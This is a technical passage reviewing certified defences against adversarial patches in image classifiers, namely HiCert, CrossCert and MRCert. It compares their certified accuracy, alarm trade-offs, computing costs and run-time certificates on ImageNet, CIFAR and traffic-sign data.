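Certified accuracy is especially misleading for large patches. On ImageNet with the MAE network, HiCert at 0.8 certifies 82.1% of images against a patch 16 pixels wide, and more than nine tenths as many at 112 pixels. Over the same range, silent certified accuracy falls from 45.1% to about 22%. Larger masks cause more disagreement and lower confidence, so HiCert raises more alarms, which don't reduce its certified accuracy.

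### Attacks on 500 images

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors with real patches. They took 500 images from each dataset and tried patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. For each image and width, they ran the attack from 80 random starting points, using the classifier's gradients to improve the patch over 150 steps each time. After every step, they checked whether each detector raised an alarm. A detector failed on an image if any of these 12,000 attempts produced a wrong label without an alarm.

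In a sample of 500 ImageNet images, HiCert at 0.8 defended 94% and the one-mask detector defended 67.2%. The paper doesn't give the patch width for these figures. It is probably not 32 pixels, because the one-mask detector certifies 69.3% of the full test set at that width, though the difference could also be chance.

The attack used full knowledge of the classifier but none of the detector. An attacker who tried to make all the masked copies agree might succeed more often, so the results may overstate the protection of images without a certificate. This concern doesn't apply to certified images, because the guarantee covers every patch of the allowed size.

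Even this attack, with a 32-pixel patch, succeeded against almost every ImageNet and CIFAR-100 image that the one-mask detector couldn't certify. On traffic signs, it succeeded against somewhat more than a quarter of the uncertified images. For ImageNet, it is therefore nearly correct to assume that an attacker will succeed against any uncertified image.

### The case for accepting more alarms

Zhou and colleagues argue that safety should usually come before convenience in safety-critical systems. They compare HiCert's alarms with maintenance interruptions at nuclear plants and frequent false alerts in earthquake warning systems. In their view, every attack that produces a wrong label should set off an alarm, even if the system can then use fewer clean images.

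The HiCert paper gives the example of a security checkpoint that inspects people or items less closely if the classifier raises no alarm. The classifier should not label a revolver with graffiti on it as a tin opener without raising an alarm. The paper identifies an ImageNet picture of a revolver that the older detectors left vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Staff at such a checkpoint need to know how far they can trust a label that comes without an alarm. On clean ImageNet images, 91.3% of the labels that the one-mask detector accepts are correct, compared with 97.5% for HiCert at 0.8. With HiCert, the share of images with a wrong label and no alarm falls from 6.6% to 1.1%, but the checkpoint would have to inspect 57% of clean inputs instead of 24%.

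When the one-mask detector raises a false alarm on a clean image, it also can't guarantee an alarm if that image is attacked. HiCert reduces the share of images with both problems from 13.2% to 0.5%.

HiCert's extra alarms are better targeted than random ones. Suppose the one-mask detector also raised an alarm at random on 43% of the inputs it would otherwise accept, so that it raised as many alarms on clean images as HiCert does at 0.8. If every attack on an uncertified image could otherwise succeed, a single attempt would still get past the random alarms on about 17.6% of images, compared with 6.2% for HiCert.

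HiCert raises an alarm on some images of a class and not on others, even though many of them are very similar. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest photographing an object several times in quick succession before deciding. This might reduce false alarms, but the certificate covers only one image at a time, so a system that accepts an object as soon as one photograph passes would give the attacker several chances to fool it.

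### How costly a missed attack must be

Whether HiCert is worth using depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose that 1% of inputs carry a patch, that every attack on an uncertified image succeeds, and that alarms on attacked inputs cost nothing. Leave out the cost of clean images that get a wrong label without an alarm. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacked and 9,900 are clean:

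| Out of 10,000 inputs | One-mask detector | HiCert at 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 30.7 | 6.2 | 24.5 fewer |
| Alarms on clean inputs | 2,386 | 5,603 | 3,217 more |

HiCert prevents 24.5 missed attacks at the price of 3,217 extra alarms. It pays only if one missed attack costs more than

$$\frac{9{,}900\times(0.566-0.241)}{100\times(0.307-0.062)}\approx 131$$

alarms. If an alarm means that a person looks at a photograph for ten seconds, a miss has to be worth about 22 minutes of that person's time. That is a low bar for a weapon at a checkpoint and a high one for sorting holiday pictures. If an alarm makes a car stop on a motorway, the alarm itself may be dangerous.

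The answer depends heavily on the attack rate. If one input in ten is attacked, a miss needs to be only about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, but if one in a thousand is attacked, it needs to be more than 1,300 times as bad.

An operator who values a miss at 130 alarms should not choose 0.8, however, because a lower threshold gives most of the benefit. With 1% of inputs attacked, each step up pays only if a miss costs at least this many alarms:

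| Change of threshold | Alarms per missed attack prevented |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 87 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 119 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 157 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 265 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 789 |

For an operator who would accept 130 false alarms to stop one more attack, the best of these thresholds is 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes sense only for an operator who would accept about 265.

Leaving out the classifier's ordinary mistakes may make HiCert look worse than it is. At 0.8, it also prevents about 545 silent errors on the 9,900 clean inputs. If each did as much harm as a missed attack, HiCert would be worth using once an error did about six times as much harm as a false alarm. Most of its value would then come from catching the classifier's own mistakes, but a plain confidence threshold on the unmasked image might also catch many of them.

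### Harmful outputs and changed labels

Researchers also disagree about which outputs a certified detector has to flag. Minority Reports, ScaleCert, PatchGuard++ and HiCert aim to flag every harmful output, meaning any wrong label on an attacked image. PatchCensor, ViP and CrossCert aim to flag every change from the label of the clean image. Their condition has $f(x)$ in place of the correct label $y$, so for every $x'$ in $\mathbb{A}(x)$,

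$$f(x')\neq f(x)\;\Longrightarrow\; w(x')=\text{True}.$$

The two conditions differ only for images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, so the choice between them doesn't affect certified accuracy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that a classifier mistakes for a sign lifting the speed limit. The clean sign sets off an alarm because the labels of its masked copies disagree. An attacker may add a patch that keeps the wrong label but makes the copies' labels agree. The system then accepts the wrong label, but this isn't a failure under the changed-label condition because the label hasn't changed.

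The changed-label condition can also certify misclassified images. Huang et al. and Li et al. require only that the masked copies agree with the original prediction, whether or not it is correct. On the MAE network, all the copies agree on a wrong label for 6.6% of clean images. Including these images raises the share of all images that a one-mask detector certifies from 69.3% to 75.9%. Both papers exclude them from certified accuracy by counting only correctly classified images.

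If the detector has to flag every harmful output, the one-mask rule could certify only 1 of the 8,751 misclassified images in the ImageNet test set, because all the masked copies would need the correct label even though the full image has a wrong one. HiCert at 0.8 certifies about two thirds of these images, but it must also raise an alarm on the clean versions of those it certifies, since they already have wrong labels. Counting these images brings HiCert's certified share to 93.8%.

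Papers also differ on whether a certified image may trigger an alarm when it is clean. Zhou and colleagues note that ScaleCert and PatchGuard++ do not allow such alarms, whereas Demasked Smoothing does. HiCert leaves the question open. The same detector can therefore score 42.4%, 82.0% or 93.8% on the same images, depending on whether an alarm on a clean image disqualifies it and whether misclassified images count.

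Even one research group has used different definitions. *CrossCert* (2024), an earlier paper by most of the HiCert researchers, used the changed-label definition. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues again call an image adversarially patched if its label changes, but they also assume that the clean label is correct, which removes the difference between the definitions.

### A correct label with no alarm

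HiCert's certificate does not stop an attacker from setting off alarms, just as the certificates of randomized smoothing do not prevent forced abstentions. The unwavering certificate in *CrossCert* rules out such alarms. If $g$ is the label that the system returns, Zhou and colleagues define the certificate as

$$g(x')=g(x)\;\text{ and }\;w(x')=\text{False}\quad\text{for every } x'\in\mathbb{A}(x).$$

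Their example is a passport gate that should still recognise a traveller whose face is partly injured or covered, without calling staff.

CrossCert raises one of its alarms when PatchCleanser finds no masked copy that keeps its label under every second mask. This can happen with the original PatchCleanser even on an image it certifies. If the copy that hides the patch has the majority label, PatchCleanser returns that label without testing the copy with a second mask. The label is correct, but CrossCert would raise a needless alarm.

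Zhou and colleagues therefore changed PatchCleanser to test every copy whenever the first-round predictions disagree. On a certified image, the copy that hides the patch always passes, so the procedure returns the correct label before it reaches the alarm step.

On ImageNet with a 2% patch and a vision transformer, CrossCert certifies detection for 63.2% of images. A simpler version that raises an alarm only when the two recovery systems disagree certifies 61.1%, so the more detailed analysis of which wrong labels both systems could share adds only about two percentage points.

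The unwavering share, 39.5% in this test, can't exceed the share that the weaker of the two recovery systems certifies. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch it is 67.7%, and on CIFAR-100 it is 39.1%. With a ResNet on CIFAR-100 it falls to 8.7%, although certified recovery is still 53.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect the cause is the training settings, which they borrowed from other datasets. Certifying the ImageNet test images took about 41 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, or roughly three seconds per image. PatchCleanser accounted for most of that time.

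## MRCert: certifying an input that may already be attacked

The certified shares in the previous sections all come from clean test images with known labels, but the operator of a deployed system cannot tell whether an input $\hat{x}$ is a clean image $x$ or a patched version of one.

### What the operator can conclude

Suppose a one-mask detector accepts $\hat{x}$. If $\hat{x}$ contains a patch, some mask hides it, and the masked copy is identical to the clean original under the same mask. The operator then knows that the original gets the accepted label when some region is masked. That label is correct if the original had one-mask agreement on the correct label. Otherwise it may be wrong, and the operator can't check which case applies because the original isn't available.

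Published percentages do not guarantee that an accepted label is correct when the input may have been attacked. Huang and colleagues write that users can trust a label that PatchCensor has verified, but they define the guarantee as a probability over a distribution of images. After fine-tuning, 90.0% of the accepted labels on clean ImageNet images are correct for a 0.5% patch and 94.6% for a 25% patch. These figures may not hold under attack. With the MAE network from HiCert, 69.3% of images have a one-mask certificate. Suppose someone attacked every image with a patch aimed at a wrong label and succeeded on all the uncertified ones. The certified images would trigger the alarm, the rest would be accepted, and every accepted label would be wrong.

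A recovered label has a similar problem. PatchCleanser returns the correct label if the original image had two-mask agreement, but its output doesn't show whether it did. Its certification procedure compares the predictions on masked copies with the correct label, which is known only for test images. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee correctness for individual images in deployment. *PatchCURE* likewise treats certified accuracy as an estimate of how robust the deployed system will be.

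### Certificates that start from the input

For recovery, Yatsura and colleagues found a way to certify the input itself. If $\hat{x}$ differs from $x$ only inside one patch, then $x$ differs from $\hat{x}$ only inside the same patch:

$$\hat{x}\in\mathbb{A}(x)\iff x\in\mathbb{A}(\hat{x}).$$

If the operator can prove that a recovery system $g$ gives the same label to every image in $\mathbb{A}(\hat{x})$, then $g(\hat{x})=g(x)$, because the unseen original $x$ is one of those images. This run-time certificate shows that no patch has changed the output, but not that the output is correct, since $g$ may misclassify the clean image too.

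Even so, if the system labels a clean image correctly, an attacker can't obtain such a certificate for a wrong label on that image. An operator could protect all of those images by treating a missing certificate as an alarm, but clean images without a certificate would then cause false alarms. Yatsura and colleagues note that certified detection has no run-time certificate, because its guarantee depends on how the detector would have treated the original image.

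### Why two-mask agreement fails after an attack

Two-mask agreement can serve as a run-time certificate if the operator replaces the unknown correct label with the raw label, which is the network's label for the unmasked input. The test is then

$$f(\hat{x}\odot m\odot m')=f(\hat{x})\quad\text{for every pair of masks } m,m'.$$

In *MRCert*, published in October 2026, Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch changes the label of an image that passes this test, the patched image fails it. Suppose a clean image $x$ passes with label $y$, and a patch turns it into $x'$ with a different raw label, $f(x')\neq y$. Some mask $m^*$ hides the patch, so $x'\odot m^*=x\odot m^*$, and this masked copy gets the label $y$. But $x'$ passes only if all its masked copies get the label $f(x')$, so it fails.

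Using more masks with the same kind of test doesn't help. A version that checks every set of four masks still includes the copy masked by $m^*$ alone, because masks may repeat. The operator would get certificates for many clean inputs but none for an input whose label the system had to correct.

The proof depends on including the raw label, which PatchCleanser never uses. A test that only compared masked copies with each other could certify a weak attack that fools the network when nothing is masked. But an attacker could defeat this test too, by making the patch change the label of just one masked copy.

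### MRCert's staged rule

MRCert applies different tests to inputs that look clean and inputs that look patched. It returns a label as follows:

1. **Two masks.** If every copy under two masks has the raw label, return the raw label.
2. **Three masks.** Otherwise, look for a mask whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks. If there is one, return that copy's label.
3. **Four masks.** Otherwise, look for a pair of different masks whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks. If there is one, return that copy's label.
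4. If all these searches fail, return the raw label.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if every copy with three masks also has that label. A label from step 2 gets one if some copy with a single mask keeps its label under any three more masks. Labels from steps 3 and 4 never get a certificate.

For example, a patch on a 50 km/h sign might make the network output "100". Step 1 fails because the copy that hides the patch still gets the label "50". If this copy keeps that label under any two further masks, step 2 returns "50". If it also keeps the label under any three, the operator receives a certificate that the system would label the clean sign "50".

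PatchCleanser adds only one further mask when it tests a masked copy, but MRCert needs two. A certificate for $x'$ has to cover every image one patch away from $x'$, and such an image may be two patches away from $x$. If the first mask misses both patches, one further mask is guaranteed to hide only one of them, and the other could keep the prediction wrong. With two further masks, some choice hides both patches and reveals that the label is wrong. Requiring more masks would make certificates harder to get without adding protection. Step 1 precedes the recovery steps so that clean images rarely reach them, because they could introduce errors.

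#### Four masks on the original

The operator wants to know which clean images will still get a certificate after any allowed attack. A strong attacker may control the label of every copy in which the patch is visible. The certificate then has to come from the copy under $m^*$, which must keep its label under any three further masks. With the patch hidden, these are simply copies of the original under four masks. Since the attacker chooses where to put the patch, any mask in the covering set could turn out to be $m^*$. The guarantee therefore requires four-mask agreement on the original:

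$$f(x\odot M)=y\quad\text{for every } M \text{ that combines four masks from the covering set},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and masks may repeat.

PatchCleanser needs the same agreement to recover from two patches, similar to how certifying an attacked input in a norm ball requires twice the radius. An input may still be certifiable after a weaker attack, even if the original input fails this condition.

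### Results on clean and attacked images

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They resized all pictures to 224 pixels wide and used patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, which cover 0.5% and 2% of the picture. MRCert and PatchCURE shared one trained network, a vision transformer whose first six layers process the picture in 14 separate strips, each 16 pixels wide. Both systems hide whole strips inside the network instead of blanking out pixels.

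The table gives results on clean ImageNet images, in percent. The third system adds a run-time certificate to the vote over narrow columns that Zhou and colleagues used in CrossCert. The table's last column is the share of images for which every attacked version is guaranteed to get both the correct label and a certificate.

| Patch width | System | Clean accuracy | Certified when clean | Certified after any attack |
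|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| 16 pixels | Column vote | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| 32 pixels | Column vote | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert has almost the same clean accuracy as PatchCURE, but it certifies fewer clean images because it requires agreement under three masks instead of two. The loss is about 6 points for the smaller patch and 14 for the larger one.

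The last column falls so steeply because larger patches can touch more strips. A 32-pixel patch can touch three strips, so every mask must hide at least three, and four masks can hide 12 of the 14. A 48-pixel patch can touch four strips, so four masks can hide the whole picture. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certifies no images against two 48-pixel patches. Since the condition is the same, MRCert can't guarantee a certificate after an attack with one such patch.

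Zhou and colleagues trained the network on copies with only one or two masks, so better training might help with smaller patches. On traffic signs, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* found that training on the defence's own masks greatly affected two-mask agreement.

#### Real patches on 500 images

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random images from each dataset, with as many starts and steps as in the HiCert tests, and kept the worst patched version of each image. With a 16-pixel patch on ImageNet, the network's raw label was correct for 14.6% of the patched images. MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images the network mislabeled, or about 150 of 427. With a 32-pixel patch, the network mislabeled every image, and MRCert certified the correct label for 24.8% of them. The corresponding rates for the two patch sizes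 were 88.1% and 80.2% on ImageNette, and 41.5% and 46.6% on CIFAR-10.

The 35.1% is lower than the guaranteed 38.7% in the table only because the two figures have different denominators. MRCert certified 44.2% of all 500 patched images, including those whose raw label stayed correct. The attack used the network's gradients but not the recovery rule, so a better attack might bring the 44.2% closer to the guaranteed 38.7%.

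PatchCURE scored zero on the same measure in all six tests. This is true by definition, because PatchCURE's run-time test passes only when the system returns the raw label, and the measure counts only images whose raw label is wrong. But PatchCURE returned the correct label for more of the patched ImageNet images than MRCert did, 67.6% against 62.4% at 16 pixels and 62.2% against 49.0% at 32 pixels. For an operator who only wants the best guess, PatchCURE is the better choice.

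#### Computing cost and the one-patch assumption

Certifying the ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on a single graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues list 38 to 41 hours for PatchCleanser and CrossCert. MRCert checks more combinations of masks, but its network runs the first six of its twelve layers only once per image.

Every run-time certificate here assumes that the input is either clean or carries one patch of at most the stated size. If it carries two separate patches, the original may lie outside $\mathbb{A}(\hat{x})$, and the proof no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues sketch an extension to more patches but leave its formal proof to future work. By the same counting, guaranteeing a certificate for inputs with two patches would require eight-mask agreement on the original.

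### Run-time certificates from a vote

Smoothing-based recovery could already certify attacked inputs in principle, but with lower clean accuracy. In the five-copy vote that Yatsura and colleagues use in Demasked Smoothing, an attack may turn a unanimous result into three to two, which a further patch could overturn. With nine copies, a unanimous result would fall to no worse than seven to two after the attack and five to four after a further patch, so the majority would hold, but each copy shows only about a ninth of the picture.

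Yatsura and colleagues tried this on a toy example with a patch covering 0.1% of the picture. On ADE20K, 42.0% of pixels met the condition, but segmentation quality on clean pictures was 19.7, against 53.1 for the model's ordinary output.

The column vote on ImageNet has the same difficulty. A 32-pixel patch can reduce the winner's lead by 100 votes, and the certificate must allow for another 100, so the original image needs a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. Only 12.1% of images are classified correctly with a lead that large.

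Using the vote for every answer, even when there is no patch, lowers clean accuracy, which on ImageNet is about ten points below MRCert's. Zhou and colleagues add that this is a security problem, because an image that the vote misclassifies when clean can receive a certificate for the wrong label. MRCert has the same weakness, though it misclassifies fewer clean images, and none of the paper's measures counts such certificates. The vote isn't always worse at certifying. On CIFAR-10 with a 32-pixel patch, it certifies slightly more images after any attack than MRCert (28.6% versus 28.2%), but its clean accuracy is lower (89.3% versus 97.6%).

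### One, two and four masks

For a single patch, the number of masks a clean image must withstand depends on what the operator needs after an attack. MRCert requires three-mask agreement to guarantee the correct label without a certificate, while PatchCleanser and PatchCURE require only two-mask agreement. The figures below are for ImageNet and a 32-pixel patch. The first comes from the MAE network in HiCert and the other two from the strip-based network, so only the last two are directly comparable.

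| Agreement on the clean original | What every attacked version gets | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| One mask | the correct label or an alarm | 69.3% |
| Two masks | the correct label | 53.4% |
| Four masks | the correct label and a certificate for the attacked input itself | 15.6% |
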